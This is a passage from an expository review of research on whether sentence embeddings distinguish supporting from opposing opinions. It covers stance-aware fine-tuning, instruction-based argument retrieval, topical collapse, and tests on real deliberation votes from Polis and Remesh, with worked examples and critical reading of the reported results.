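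In real embeddings, the direction that separates supporters from opponents may differ from one topic to the next. This may be why Sobhani and colleagues did better with one classifier per target. Clustering the statements on a single topic will sometimes separate them by stance, if stance is the main difference left. But statements on one topic also differ in length, tone and the reasons they give, and k-means, which uses no stance labels, may group them by those differences instead.

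The target matters even more, because a statement can only be for or against something. Statement 4, "AI should alert someone when a user plans violence", supports the claim that AI should help to prevent crime, but most readers would count it as partly against the claim that AI should never disclose a conversation. Its ordinary embedding is the same in both cases, because the model computes it before anyone has chosen a claim. Sobhani and colleagues note that the label of the tweet on pregnancy would likewise change from "favour" to "against" if the target were the pro-life movement.

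To detect stance, the system in *TATA* gives the network the passage and the topic together. Hanley and Durumeric trained one embedding to place texts on the same topic close together and another to place texts with the same stance close together, whatever their topic. A classifier then learned from labelled examples how to combine the two, so the system doesn't rely on one distance to measure both topic and stance.

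### Training on arguments from a debating site

Models that read two texts together are slow if the aim is to compare everything with everything. Ghafouri (2024), in *NLP-Driven Approaches to Measuring Online Polarization and Radicalization*, estimates that an older model of this kind, needing 32 milliseconds per pair, would take about four and a half hours to compare 1,000 sentences with one another. With embeddings it would take under five minutes. At the same speed, comparing all 3,179 opinions from Hiroshima's survey would mean about 5 million pairs and 45 hours. (If officials had one claim in mind and wanted each opinion's stance toward it, there would be only 3,179 pairs, which would take less than two minutes. The speed of embeddings matters mainly when nobody has stated a claim, or when there are very many.)

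This motivated an early attempt to build stance into the embeddings themselves. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2, the popular model that placed "Global warming is a hoax" close to "Global warming is real".

They first tested the untuned model on arguments from Kialo, comparing the cosine similarities of agreeing pairs with those of opposing pairs. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ more, was only 0.004. A pair's similarity therefore gave almost no indication of whether the two arguments agreed. NV-Embed-v1, a far larger model that led a popular leaderboard at the time, had the same problem.

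The same untuned model did much better on a set of plain contradictions, where the divergence between contradicting and entailing pairs was 3.5. This may be partly because an entailed sentence is often nearly a paraphrase of the original, so the model can easily place the two close together. But the contrast shows that a good result on contradictions is weak evidence of how a model will do on real arguments, in which people rarely repeat their opponent's sentence with one word changed.

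For training, the team made over a million pairs from Kialo's debates. An argument for a claim agrees with that claim, and an argument against it opposes it. Two arguments attached to the same claim agree if both are for it or both against it. They also made triplets, each consisting of an anchor (the claim), an argument for it and an argument against it. The loss for a triplet is

max( D(anchor, for) − D(anchor, against) + m, 0 ),

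where D is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin that the researchers choose. Take statement 1 as the anchor and measure distance as 1 minus the cosine. In the earlier example, statement 3 agreed with it at a similarity of 0.80 and statement 2 opposed it at 0.84, so the distances are 0.20 and 0.16. With a margin of 0.4, the loss is 0.20 − 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.44. It reaches zero only when the opposing statement is at least 0.4 farther away than the agreeing one, for instance at similarities of 0.40 and 0.80.

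Many replies make sense only in context. "I disagree" may be an argument against "Abortion is murder", but on its own it isn't a statement about abortion. The team therefore removed pairs and triplets whose texts scored as too dissimilar under the original model.

Fine-tuning raised the divergence between agreeing and opposing pairs from 0.004 to 0.44 on debates that were not in the training data. This fine-tuning adjusted only about 2% as many parameters as the model contains, and the model's correlation with human similarity ratings on the STS Benchmark fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Adjusting all the parameters with the same settings raised the divergence to 0.71 but lowered the correlation to 0.63. As with negation, the better a model separated opposing statements, the worse it measured general similarity.

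The training labels are a weak measure of shared values because they treat two arguments against the same claim as agreeing, whatever their reasons. One person may oppose private conversations because the police need evidence, and another because companies should be free to use the data. The model learns to place these arguments together, even though the two people might not endorse each other's arguments. The labels record how arguments relate to a claim, so they don't show whether the model can predict real votes.

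Ghafouri also describes a search of 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress. With the untuned model, the query "Abortion is healthcare" returned 129 tweets above a similarity of 0.70, and 76% of them came from Democrats. Four of the five closest matches came from Republicans, including one that contained the words "abortion is NOT healthcare". Fine-tuning raised the Democratic share to 91%. For the query "Abortion is murder", it raised the Republican share from 67% to 80%.

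This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The researchers used party as a stand-in for stance. They also applied the same similarity threshold to both models, although fine-tuning had changed the scale of the scores. As a result, the number of results fell from 129 to 47 for one query and from 141 to 15 for the other. A stricter threshold might have improved the untuned model's results too. Ghafouri presents the search as a demonstration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

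### Telling the model which side to find

Some newer embedding models accept an instruction along with the query, so a user can simply ask for one side. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether this works. Their query joins an instruction, such as "Find statements endorsing", to a claim, and the model ranks a collection of arguments by cosine similarity to the whole query. Every argument in the collection then falls into one of four kinds. For a query that asks for statements endorsing "AI should keep what users tell it private", they might be:

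| Kind of document | Invented example |
|---|---|
| This claim, requested side | "My conversations must never be passed on." |
| This claim, wrong side | "AI should not keep what users tell it private." |
| Another claim, requested side | "Free rubbish collection is a good idea." |
| Another claim, other side | "Free rubbish collection is a waste of money." |

Only arguments that support the claim count as correct results. If the collection has four supporting arguments for a claim, the test counts how many of the top four results are correct.

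The team tested BGE-Large, Instructor-XL and the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B on claims held out from the training data. Without fine-tuning, Qwen did best, with 59.7% of its results correct, but another 39.7% were arguments about the right claim from the wrong side. Nearly all its results were therefore on topic, but only about 60% of those took the requested side, when chance would give about half. The equivalent figures were 54% for Instructor-XL and 52% for BGE-Large. Qwen also returned the wrong side more often when the instruction asked for arguments against a claim (43.0%) than when it asked for arguments in favour (36.3%).

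To find out why, Sparacino and colleagues removed words from the query one at a time and recorded how the similarity changed:

Δ(w) = sim(query without w, document) − sim(query, document).

If the model follows the instruction, removing the stance word "endorsing" from the query should raise the similarity of wrong-side documents, because the query no longer excludes them, and lower the similarity of right-side documents. In the untuned Qwen model, removing the word raised the similarity of wrong-side documents by 0.035 on average and lowered that of right-side documents by 0.008. Including the word therefore raised the similarity of right-side documents relative to wrong-side ones by about 0.043.

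Suppose that, without the stance word, statement 2 had a similarity of 0.84 to the privacy query and statement 3 had 0.80, as before. Statement 2, the opponent's, leads by 0.04 because it repeats nearly the whole claim. Adding "endorsing" would roughly cancel that lead, but if the lead were 0.10, the opponent's statement would still come first. These are averages from other texts, and the effect varied a good deal between documents, but they show how weak the instruction was compared with a difference in wording.

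If the instruction asked for statements rejecting the claim, the same model would probably rank statement 2 first again, this time correctly. A test that used only such queries would greatly overstate the model's ability to detect stance.

### Fine-tuning fixes one error and causes another

The team then fine-tuned all three models on triplets of a query, an argument from the requested side and an argument about the same claim from the other side. Qwen's wrong-side results fell from 39.7% to 2.0%, and its correct results rose to 95.0%. The other two models reached 82% and 84% correct. After training, the stance word's effect grew about tenfold, from 0.043 to about 0.44, so it would easily outweigh a difference in wording like the one between statements 2 and 3.

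These held-out claims came from the same dataset as the training claims. On a validation set of arguments written by GPT-5, wrong-side results also fell, from 28.9% to 1.5%. But results that took the requested stance on a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, and for Instructor-XL they rose from 7.5% to 22.7%. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse: the model becomes so sensitive to whether a text supports or attacks something that it is not sensitive enough to what the text is about. In the example, a search for people who endorse private conversations might return someone who endorses free rubbish collection.

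The training explains this fairly well. Both arguments in every triplet were about the claim in the query, so the model could not use topic to tell them apart. In the usual training, topic alone is enough to do this.

The word-removal test supports the same conclusion. The words of the claim accounted for 75% of the total change in similarity in the untuned Qwen model and 64% after fine-tuning, with the words of the instruction accounting for the rest. One query asked for evidence disproving that Shakespeare wrote all the plays attributed to him. In the tuned model, "disproving" had a large effect on the results, while the nouns in the claim had almost none. The rise in off-topic results is stronger evidence than the drop in the claim's share, since a model that follows instructions should respond to them more. Removing a word can also make a query ungrammatical, which may change the similarity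 for unrelated reasons.

The drawback of fine-tuning was greatest on specialised material. On a small medical dataset with 14 claims about treating brain tumours, the share of correct results fell from 66.6% to 63.9% after fine-tuning, because the share of arguments about other claims rose from 12.3% to 32.4%. The arguments in such a collection are very similar, so the model has to distinguish topics precisely. A consultation on a single policy may resemble this dataset more than a collection of unrelated claims.

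A common remedy for poor search results is a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each of the top results and reorders them. Models that read both texts together did much better on negation, but this advantage did not carry over to stance when Qwen3-Reranker-8B was tested without further training. It lowered the wrong-side share in the untuned model's results only from 39.7% to 38.5%. In the fine-tuned model's results, it raised that share from 2.0% to 35.3% and cut the correct results from 95.0% to 64.5%. Developers usually train rerankers to recognise relevance, and this one did remove nearly all the off-topic results, but an argument against a claim is highly relevant to it. Reading two texts together allows a model to compare their stances, but the model still has to be trained to do so.

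### Balanced training

Sparacino and colleagues tried to prevent topical collapse by changing the training examples while keeping their number at 31,800. In the balanced version, the unwanted argument in a triplet took the opposite stance on the same claim, the requested stance on another claim, or the opposite stance on another claim. These three types were equally common, so the model had to use both topic and stance.

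A second version also replaced half of the natural wrong-side arguments with artificial ones. Natural arguments for and against a claim share few words, so a model may learn to tell them apart by vocabulary. To prevent this, the team had Gemini 3.5 Flash reverse the stance of arguments while keeping most of their words. Negating an argument would often make it false, and a model might learn to detect falsehoods instead of stance, so the rewritten arguments accepted the facts but denied that they supported the conclusion. For example, an argument that Atlantis was not real because nobody has found its ruins became an argument that the lack of ruins does not disprove that it existed. The average word overlap between opposing arguments rose from 0.09 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

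The results for Qwen cover two sets of new claims: TFU Evaluation, with 750 claims, and AVeriTeC, with 1,746 claims from a fact-checking dataset.

| Test set | Training | Correct | Wrong side | Another claim, requested side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFU Evaluation | None | 62.8% | 33.5% | 2.3% |
| TFU Evaluation | Same-claim opponents only | 82.4% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| TFU Evaluation | Balanced | 83.5% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
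| TFU Evaluation | Balanced, with rewritten arguments | 84.5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| AVeriTeC | None | 53.1% | 33.0% | 9.3% |
| AVeriTeC | Same-claim opponents only | 65.0% | 3.0% | 29.2% |
| AVeriTeC | Balanced | 65.5% | 3.6% | 28.3% |
| AVeriTeC | Balanced, with rewritten arguments | 67.0% | 4.2% | 26.2% |

Balanced training helped only modestly. Most of the improvement over the untuned model came from the first round of fine-tuning. After all the changes, about a quarter of the results on AVeriTeC were about a different claim, nearly three times as many as before any fine-tuning.

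The two smaller models could not keep both abilities. With balanced training and rewritten arguments instead of the simpler training, the wrong-side share on TFU Evaluation rose from 12.4% to 23.2% for BGE-Large and from 17.5% to 31.4% for Instructor-XL. Size may be the reason, but the three models also differ in design, so the experiment can't show whether size is the cause.

Adding a small weight for keyword matching also helped keep the search on topic. It raised Qwen's correct results from 69.0% to 72.3% on the medical claims and from 67.0% to 69.7% on AVeriTeC. However, keyword matching does not distinguish support from opposition, so wrong-side results increased too, and there was no overall gain on TFU Evaluation.

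Models may also score lower on what the public writes. Arguments in these datasets often begin with an explicit statement of stance, such as "The claim is true because" or "The claim is false because", but few people begin a consultation response that way. A model could do well on the test by learning to recognise such openings, and would then struggle to identify the stance of a sentence like "My conversations must never be passed on".

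### When nobody has stated a claim

Still, there is good evidence that an embedding model can learn to separate support from opposition when it is given a claim. An official looking for responses that oppose a particular proposal could search with a tuned model, then have people or a language model check the results.

Clustering is a different task because it compares responses with one another, without a query that states the claim or the stance word. Sparacino and colleagues measured only the similarity between queries and arguments, so their results do not show how similar two arguments would be in the tuned space. Topical collapse would be a particular problem for clustering, because a cluster might consist of people who all oppose something but have no proposal in common.

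The model that Ghafouri and colleagues trained compares statements directly, without an instruction. But it learned what counts as agreement from debates in which every argument was attached to a written claim. In an open consultation, someone has to write those claims first, and the choice of claims affects who appears to disagree. Statements 1, 2 and 3 disagree about whether AI should keep conversations private. But if the claim is "AI should help to prevent violence", statement 4 supports it and the other three may take no position.

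Even a well-chosen claim may be too coarse. Zhang argues that attitudes to complex subjects have several dimensions, and gives the example of a person who accepts climate science but opposes carbon taxes. Annotators who must give such a person a single label will choose differently depending on which dimension they consider more important. Statement 4 is hard to label for the same reason, since we can't tell from it whether its author would vote for statement 1.

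## Does similarity to a person's own words predict how that person votes?

Most participants on a large deliberation platform vote on only a small share of its statements. Platforms usually estimate the missing votes from patterns in the votes that people did cast, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains. People's own words might also help. If someone has written "AI should keep what users tell it private", a platform could find statements with similar embeddings and predict that the person would approve of them.

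Votes can also show whether such predictions are right. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair and colleagues tested embedding models on triplets taken from real participants: an anchor a that the person wrote, a statement p that they rated higher and a statement n that they rated lower. A model gets the triplet right if its margin is positive:

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) > 0.

Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets that a model gets right.

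### Whose votes they were

The 11 datasets come from Polis, Remesh and a set of surveys for generative social choice, a method in which a language model drafts a few statements to represent a population. In those surveys, people expressed their views in their own words and rated AI-written statements from 0 to 6. Together, the datasets contain 1,462 participants, 3,958 statements and about 1.46 million triplets. The last column below gives the accuracy of sentence-T5-XL, the best of the untuned models.

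| Source | Subject | Participants | Of these, in the test | Statements | Triplets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social choice survey | Abortion, first group | 100 | 30 | 5 | 846 | 81.1% |
| Social choice survey | Abortion, second group | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3,513 | 70.5% |
| Social choice survey | Chatbot personalisation | 100 | 30 | 6 | 1,104 | 69.7% |
| Remesh | Campus protests | 298 | 90 | 1,011 | 21,989 | 65.8% |
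| Remesh | Foreign intervention | 289 | 87 | 764 | 12,428 | 61.1% |
| Remesh | Right to assemble | 295 | 89 | 1,274 | 28,340 | 69.9% |
| Polis | Seattle minimum wage | 13 | 4 | 29 | 1,103 | 60.7% |
| Polis | Bowling Green | 222 | 67 | 607 | 1,363,191 | 57.6% |
| Polis | Brexit | 11 | 4 | 50 | 2,468 | 56.4% |
| Polis | Canadian electoral reform | 19 | 6 | 151 | 19,366 | 55.5% |
| Polis | Universal basic income | 15 | 5 | 51 | 4,643 | 69.2% |

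Bowling Green supplies 93% of the triplets, because every approval can pair with every rejection. Someone who approved of 50 statements and rejected 50 yields 2,500 triplets for each text they wrote. The researchers averaged the 11 accuracies with equal weight so that Bowling Green would not dominate the result. But four of the Polis conversations then make up four elevenths of the average, even though they have only 19 test participants between them.

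Results for those four conversations are very unstable. On Brexit, sentence-T5-XL scores 56.4% if every triplet counts equally and 69.9% if each of the four participants counts equally. On universal basic income, the two figures are 69.2% and 55.0%. But the overall result doesn't depend on these 19 people. Without them, the model's average would rise from 65% to 68%.

A participant's own text may also be a poor guide to their views. Polis treats participants as agreeing with the statements they submit, without checking whether they do. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, used participants' earlier votes to predict whether they would agree with their own statements. For 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with enough data, the prediction was disagreement. Some of these must be prediction errors, but people may also submit a statement just to see how others react. Such a statement would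 give even a perfect model misleading evidence of the person's views.

### A real but weak signal

For the Remesh and Polis data, Blair and colleagues sorted the statements that people had voted on into five equal bands, from least to most similar to the voter's own text. In all four models they examined, approval rose from each band to the next, climbing 15 to 20 percentage points in total, from a little over 40% to about 60%. Similarity therefore predicts votes to some extent, but people did not approve roughly four in ten of the statements closest to their own words.

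Pooling the conversations may have exaggerated the rise. If one conversation had both more similar texts and more agreement than the others, it would fill the top band and raise approval there, even if similarity did not predict votes within any single conversation. Triplets avoid this problem because each one compares two statements judged by the same person.

On the triplets, 25 existing models averaged between 52.7% and 65.2%, and newer models evidently had little advantage. The best model, sentence-T5-XL, dates from a 2022 paper. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large came second with 62.9%. Voyage AI's three Voyage-4 models, released in January 2026, scored between 59.3% and 60.5%, at most 1.2 points above their predecessor, voyage-3-large (59.3%).

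Instructing models to look for agreement did not help either. Two of the models accept instructions, and the team used one that asked for statements that "share the same stance and underlying values". These two models scored lowest, with 53.8% for Qwen2-1.5B-instruct and 52.7% for Stella-en-1.5B. Qwen's score was the same when the instruction described an ordinary web search.

Training on stance barely changed the average score. The version of all-mpnet-base-v2 that Ghafouri and colleagues trained on Kialo debates averaged 58.5%, against 57.8% for the original. The trained version scored much higher on Seattle's minimum wage (68.1% against 54.4%) and much lower on chatbot personalisation (36.4% against 60.4%). The ability to detect whether an argument supports a written claim is apparently not enough to predict which statements a person will approve of.

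The signal is weaker still when software uses it to group people. The team averaged the embeddings of each Remesh participant's comments, then ran k-means on the averages with between 3 and 10 clusters. With sentence-T5-XL, people approved of comments from their own cluster 5.6 percentage points more often than of other comments. The difference ranged from 1.4 points on the right to assemble to 9.7 points on campus protests, both with three clusters. Random clusters gave a difference of at most half a point, so the embedding clusters did carry some information about approval. But because people approved of comments from their own cluster only slightly more often than of others, a report that presented such a cluster as a shared view would overstate its members' agreement.

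Random guessing is also a weak baseline for triplets, because nearly everyone approves of some statements. Suppose that 90% of people approve of one statement and 30% of another, and that the two votes are independent. Out of 100 people, 63 would approve of only the first and 3 of only the second. A model that always placed the first statement closer, whoever had written the anchor, would get 63 of these 66 triplets right. On Polis, Gelauff found that 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from other people drew more agreement than disagreement, so a participant's rejections may often fall on the few statements that most others reject too. If popular statements also tend to lie closer to everybody's texts, perhaps because their wording is typical, part of the signal comes from the statements rather than the individual.

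### Two parts of a similarity score

To explain where the signal might come from, Blair and colleagues treat each embedding as the sum of two parts at right angles to each other. The preference part, marked S, follows stance and values on the topic in question. The nuisance part, marked T, holds everything else, including subject matter, wording and style. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is simply the sum of the products of their coordinates, written with a dot. For an anchor a and a statement x,

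cos(a, x) = (a_S + a_T) · (x_S + x_T) = a_S · x_S + a_T · x_T.

The mixed products a_S · x_T and a_T · x_S are zero because the parts are at right angles. Subtracting the cosine for n from the cosine for p splits the margin in the same way:

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_T · (p_T − n_T) = Δ_S + Δ_T.

In the invented privacy embeddings, the vocabulary coordinate is the nuisance part and the stance coordinate is the preference part. With statement 1 (0.96, 0.28) as the anchor, statement 3 (0.6, 0.8) as p and statement 2 (0.96, −0.28) as n,

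Δ_S = 0.28 × (0.8 + 0.28) = 0.3024

Δ_T = 0.96 × (0.6 − 0.96) = −0.3456.

The margin is their sum, −0.0432. The preference part favours the agreeing statement, but the nuisance part favours the opposing one by slightly more, so the opposing statement ranks higher.

The cosine is therefore only an approximation of what a person wants. In the paper's model, people like a statement less the farther it lies from their own position within the preference part, so the value of x to them is −‖a_S − x_S‖². The difference in value between p and n is then

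2Δ_S + ‖n_S‖² − ‖p_S‖².

The cosine margin leaves out the last two terms and adds Δ_T, which does not affect the person's preferences. The missing terms matter when a statement takes the person's side but more strongly than the person does. On the stance coordinate, statement 3 is 0.52 from the anchor and statement 2 is 0.56 from it, so in this model the writer of statement 1 only barely prefers "My conversations must never be passed on" to a statement on the opposite side.

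The same split applies to the real opinion about religion and politics, probably on abortion. Untuned sentence-T5-XL placed this opinion closer to its reversed version than to the reworded version that agrees with it. The example below shows one way the two cosines could arise. The cosines are real, but the parts are invented for illustration.

| Version | Preference part | Nuisance part | Cosine |
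|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, in other words | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Reversed, in nearly the same words | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Difference | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Many other splits would give the same totals, so a good score on real votes is hard to interpret. The model may be responding to what people want, or to wording that people on the same side happen to share.

### Opposite stance, same words

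To separate these explanations, Blair and colleagues made hard triplets, each consisting of a real anchor and two rewrites of it. GPT-4o rewrote 875 anchors, up to 100 from each dataset. One rewrite reversed the stance but kept as much of the wording as possible. The other kept the stance and values but changed as much of the wording as possible.

The resulting contrast in wording is extreme. On another set of anchors, the same instructions produced an average overlap of 0.70 between an anchor and its reversed version and 0.12 between an anchor and the version that agreed. (Overlap here is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either.)

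| Model | Triplets from real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

The very low scores are more informative than sentence-T5-XL's 48.3%. In a test of this size, random guessing would usually score between 47% and 53%. The model may therefore detect nothing relevant, or it may detect both stance and wording, with the two effects roughly canceling out.

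BGE-large-en-v1.5 scored 6.3%, which is too low to be guessing. It put the reversed statement closer in about 820 of 875 cases, so its embeddings must respond consistently to something that favours that statement. That is most likely the wording, which the test varied on purpose. In terms of the split, Δ_T outweighed Δ_S about 94% of the time. The embeddings may still contain information about stance, and the remedies in the same paper recover a good deal of it from sentence-T5-XL.

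### How far the hard triplets support the explanation

Blair and colleagues infer from the drop in accuracy that the signal in real votes comes "almost entirely" from the nuisance part. That conclusion is stronger than the hard triplets can support.

A drop in accuracy on hard triplets shows how much wording can influence the cosine, but it does not show how much wording contributed to the score on ordinary text. A hypothetical model illustrates this. Its Δ_S is always 0.03, and in ordinary triplets its Δ_T is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, so wording is unrelated to preference. The model gets 62% of ordinary triplets right, and only the preference part, Δ_S, lifts it above chance. In hard triplets where Δ_T averages −0.15 with the same standard deviation, accuracy falls to 12%. The real models show much the same drop, although wording never helped the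 hypothetical one.

Such results depend heavily on which pairs are compared. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) wrote four variants of each of 20 instructions and hypotheses, covering every combination of same or opposite meaning and close or distant wording. Frias measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen opposing pair; guessing gives 0.5. When closely worded reversals were compared with distantly worded agreements, as in the hard triplets, every model's AUROC was at most 0.04. With wording held equal, the same models' AUROCs were between 0.44 and 0.82.

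The strongest models did even better when both the reversal and the paraphrase stayed close to the original wording. A BGE model reached 0.90 on one task and 0.79 on the other. The experiment was small, with ten pairs for each combination in each task and a single annotator, and it did not use political opinions. But the results fit the earlier experiment with sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, where bge-large-en-v1.5, the model that scored 6.3%, put a near-paraphrase closer than a negation in about 80% of cases. That model can often detect a reversal, but it fails when the statement that agrees uses very different vocabulary.

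The labels of the hard triplets are also somewhat doubtful. No participant voted on the rewritten statements, so the labels depend on GPT-4o having followed its instructions, and Blair and colleagues report no check by human readers. In the abortion example, the version that supposedly agrees calls for secular legislation but never says that abortion should be legal, so a secular opponent of abortion could endorse it.

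The instructions contain another debatable case. The original statement is that renewable energy must come before everything else, and its supposed opposite is that it is worth considering but should not come before everything else. Many supporters of renewable energy would accept the second statement. Some of them might reject the version that is meant to agree with the original, which is that fossil fuels are the greatest threat and the government must act.

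Wrong labels could not fully explain the lowest scores, however. If one in ten triplets were mislabeled, BGE-large-en-v1.5 would have at most 16% right instead of 6%. The same error rate could raise sentence-T5-XL from 48% to as much as 58%, which would suggest a weak signal instead of no visible one.

### How often wording and stance conflict

How much the hard triplets matter in practice depends on how often people write such pairs. Blair and colleagues suggest that such pairs are rare in natural data, which is why they generated them, but they give no count.

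Milder conflicts seem to be common. The team showed GPT-4o 913 triplets from real votes that their improved version of sentence-T5-XL had got wrong, and asked it to choose the most likely cause of each error. GPT-4o attributed 61% of the errors to misleading surface similarity and another 20.5% to anchors that said too little about the person's views, a problem that a better embedding model can't fix. This second problem was concentrated in Polis, where comments are short. It accounted for 73% of the errors on Bowling Green and 6% of those on the social choice surveys, where people wrote more.

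The question a consultation asks probably matters too. People can answer "Should AI keep conversations private?" by repeating its words with or without a "not", so it should produce many opposing answers with nearly the same wording. People have less to repeat when the question is broad, such as Hiroshima's about the prefecture's digital future.

Independent evidence suggests that wording often follows stance. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that among US representatives in 2021, Democrats were more likely to use phrases such as "gun violence", and Republicans phrases such as "illegal immigrants" and "gas prices". An embedding model that recognised such phrases could predict many votes without representing anyone's position on a particular proposal.

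But these phrases mostly show that the parties talk about different subjects. People discussing one proposal already share a subject, so their vocabulary may reveal less about which side they are on. *Polarization and Morality* (2024), a study of abortion debates on Reddit, gives an example of word choice within one subject, immigration: "illegal alien" and "illegal immigrant" can refer to the same person, but the speaker's choice may reveal their attitude.

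A more direct test would be to predict the votes in the 11 datasets from shared words alone. If word overlap reached 58% or 59%, as all-mpnet-base-v2 and BGE-large-en-v1.5 did, wording could plausibly explain the models' whole advantage over guessing.

Of the four models, the two that did best on hard triplets, sentence-T5-XL and e5-large-v2, also did best on real votes. With so few models, this is only a hint that sensitivity to stance, and not just wording, contributes to ordinary predictions. The contribution may be small, since e5-large-v2 beat BGE-large-en-v1.5 by 20 points on hard triplets but by only about one point on real votes.

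Shared wording plausibly explains much of the signal, but the claim that it explains the signal "almost entirely" is unproven. If the explanation is even partly right, standardising consultation texts before embedding them, as the team that analysed France's Grand Débat did, may remove differences in vocabulary that separate supporters from opponents.

### Models outside the test

The hard-triplet test covered only four of the 25 models. It did not include OpenAI's or Voyage AI's models, so the figures of 6% and 8% may not apply to them. The test on real votes also left out several of the strongest recent models, including the top five embedding models in the ranking in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026): Octen-8B, two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, Nemotron-8B and KaLM-12B.

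Similar tests in other fields suggest that recent models differ widely. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested models on how concepts relate to one another, including hard cases in which the wrong answer resembles the right one. Qwen3-Embedding-8B got 56.4% of the hard cases right, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 15.5% and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B got 13.5%. The OpenAI model had come second on real votes, so a model that does relatively well on votes may still be misled by wording. But relations between concepts are very different from political opinions, and these figures can't replace a hard-triplet test of the same models.

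*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models, including the recent Jina v5 family, across more than 275 languages. Each test compared a translated sentence with its English original and an altered English version, and the model had to place the original closer to the translation. Models detected explicit negation most easily and had more trouble with antonyms and with sentences that swapped who did what to whom.

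They also did worse on longer texts. On one of the datasets, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. People often explain their reasons at length and state their position once, so embedding models may also miss the stance in a long consultation response.

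## Can votes or constructed examples correct an embedding?

If a model places opposing statements close together because they share words, further training on examples in which shared words are misleading might correct it. People's votes on some of the statements might also show which parts of an embedding matter. Blair and colleagues tried both ideas, mainly on sentence-T5-XL, the untuned model that had best predicted real votes. Both improved its predictions, the votes far more than the constructed examples, but neither improved the clusters much.

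### Training on examples with misleading wording

The researchers call their training method decorrelated preference tuning because it breaks the usual correlation between what people want and how they word it. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of these opinions into hard triplets, using the same instructions as for the test.

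This produced 10,000 triplets. Each training run used only 750 of them and took under 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. None of the training text came from the 11 datasets of real votes, although the researchers apparently used some of those votes to choose settings such as the number of triplets.

The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option. With cosine similarity as the score, an anchor a, a preferred statement p and a rejected statement n, the loss is

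log( 1 + exp( −(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)) ) ).

In the example about religion and politics, untuned sentence-T5-XL gave the agreeing version a similarity of 0.82 and the reversed version 0.87. The margin of −0.05 corresponds to a 49% probability of preferring the agreeing version and a loss of 0.718. After tuning, the similarities were 0.81 and 0.79, so the model ranked the two correctly, with a loss of 0.683. But they were only 0.02 apart, and a program that merged texts with a similarity above 0.75 would still merge both with the original.

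### Why the theorem holds and what it assumes

Blair and colleagues also prove that hard triplets reward a model for giving less weight to wording. Recall that the cosine margin is the sum of a preference part, Δ_S, and a nuisance part, Δ_T, which covers wording, style and subject matter. Suppose the nuisance part had an adjustable weight λ, so that the margin became Δ_S + λΔ_T. Ordinary cosine has λ = 1. For the invented privacy statements, Δ_S was 0.3024 and Δ_T was −0.3456, which gives:

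| Weight λ on the nuisance part | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cosine) | −0.043 | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.630 |
| 0 | 0.302 | 0.553 |
| −1 | 0.648 | 0.421 |

The theorem extends this from one triplet to the average over many. It assumes that, among triplets with the same preference parts, the nuisance part on average never favours the preferred statement and at least sometimes favours the rejected one. Under this assumption, adding a little of the nuisance part at λ = 0 raises the average loss. The loss is convex in λ, meaning that its slope never decreases as λ grows, so it keeps rising from 0 to 1. Every weight from 0 up to but not including 1 therefore gives a lower loss than ordinary cosine.

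The loss is lower still in the table's last row, λ = −1, where the model would favour statements because their wording differs from the anchor's. That would help on hard triplets but not with real people, because people who agree often use the same words. The researchers therefore stopped training after 46 small updates instead of letting the loss fall as far as it could. In a separate test, they let training adjust four times as many parameters, and accuracy on real votes fell to 63.8%, below the untuned model's 65.2%.

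The theorem does not show that tuning will improve vote predictions. It compares losses only on hard triplets, and it applies to a fixed embedding with an adjustable weight, whereas the actual training changes the network that produces the embedding. It also assumes that preference and nuisance occupy separate directions. Nobody knows those directions for a real model, so the researchers could not check directly whether their triplets met the condition.

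### How much the tuning helped

The results for the four models they tuned were:

| Model | Real votes, before | Real votes, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

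Training improves accuracy on hard triplets a lot but accuracy on real votes only slightly, and it can even make the latter worse. Blair and colleagues trained sentence-T5-XL on easy triplets, in which the agreeing statement kept nearly all the anchor's words and the opposing one used different words. Accuracy on hard triplets still rose from 48.3% to 71.1%, but accuracy on real votes fell to 64.3%. A better score on constructed opposites therefore doesn't guarantee that a model predicts votes better.

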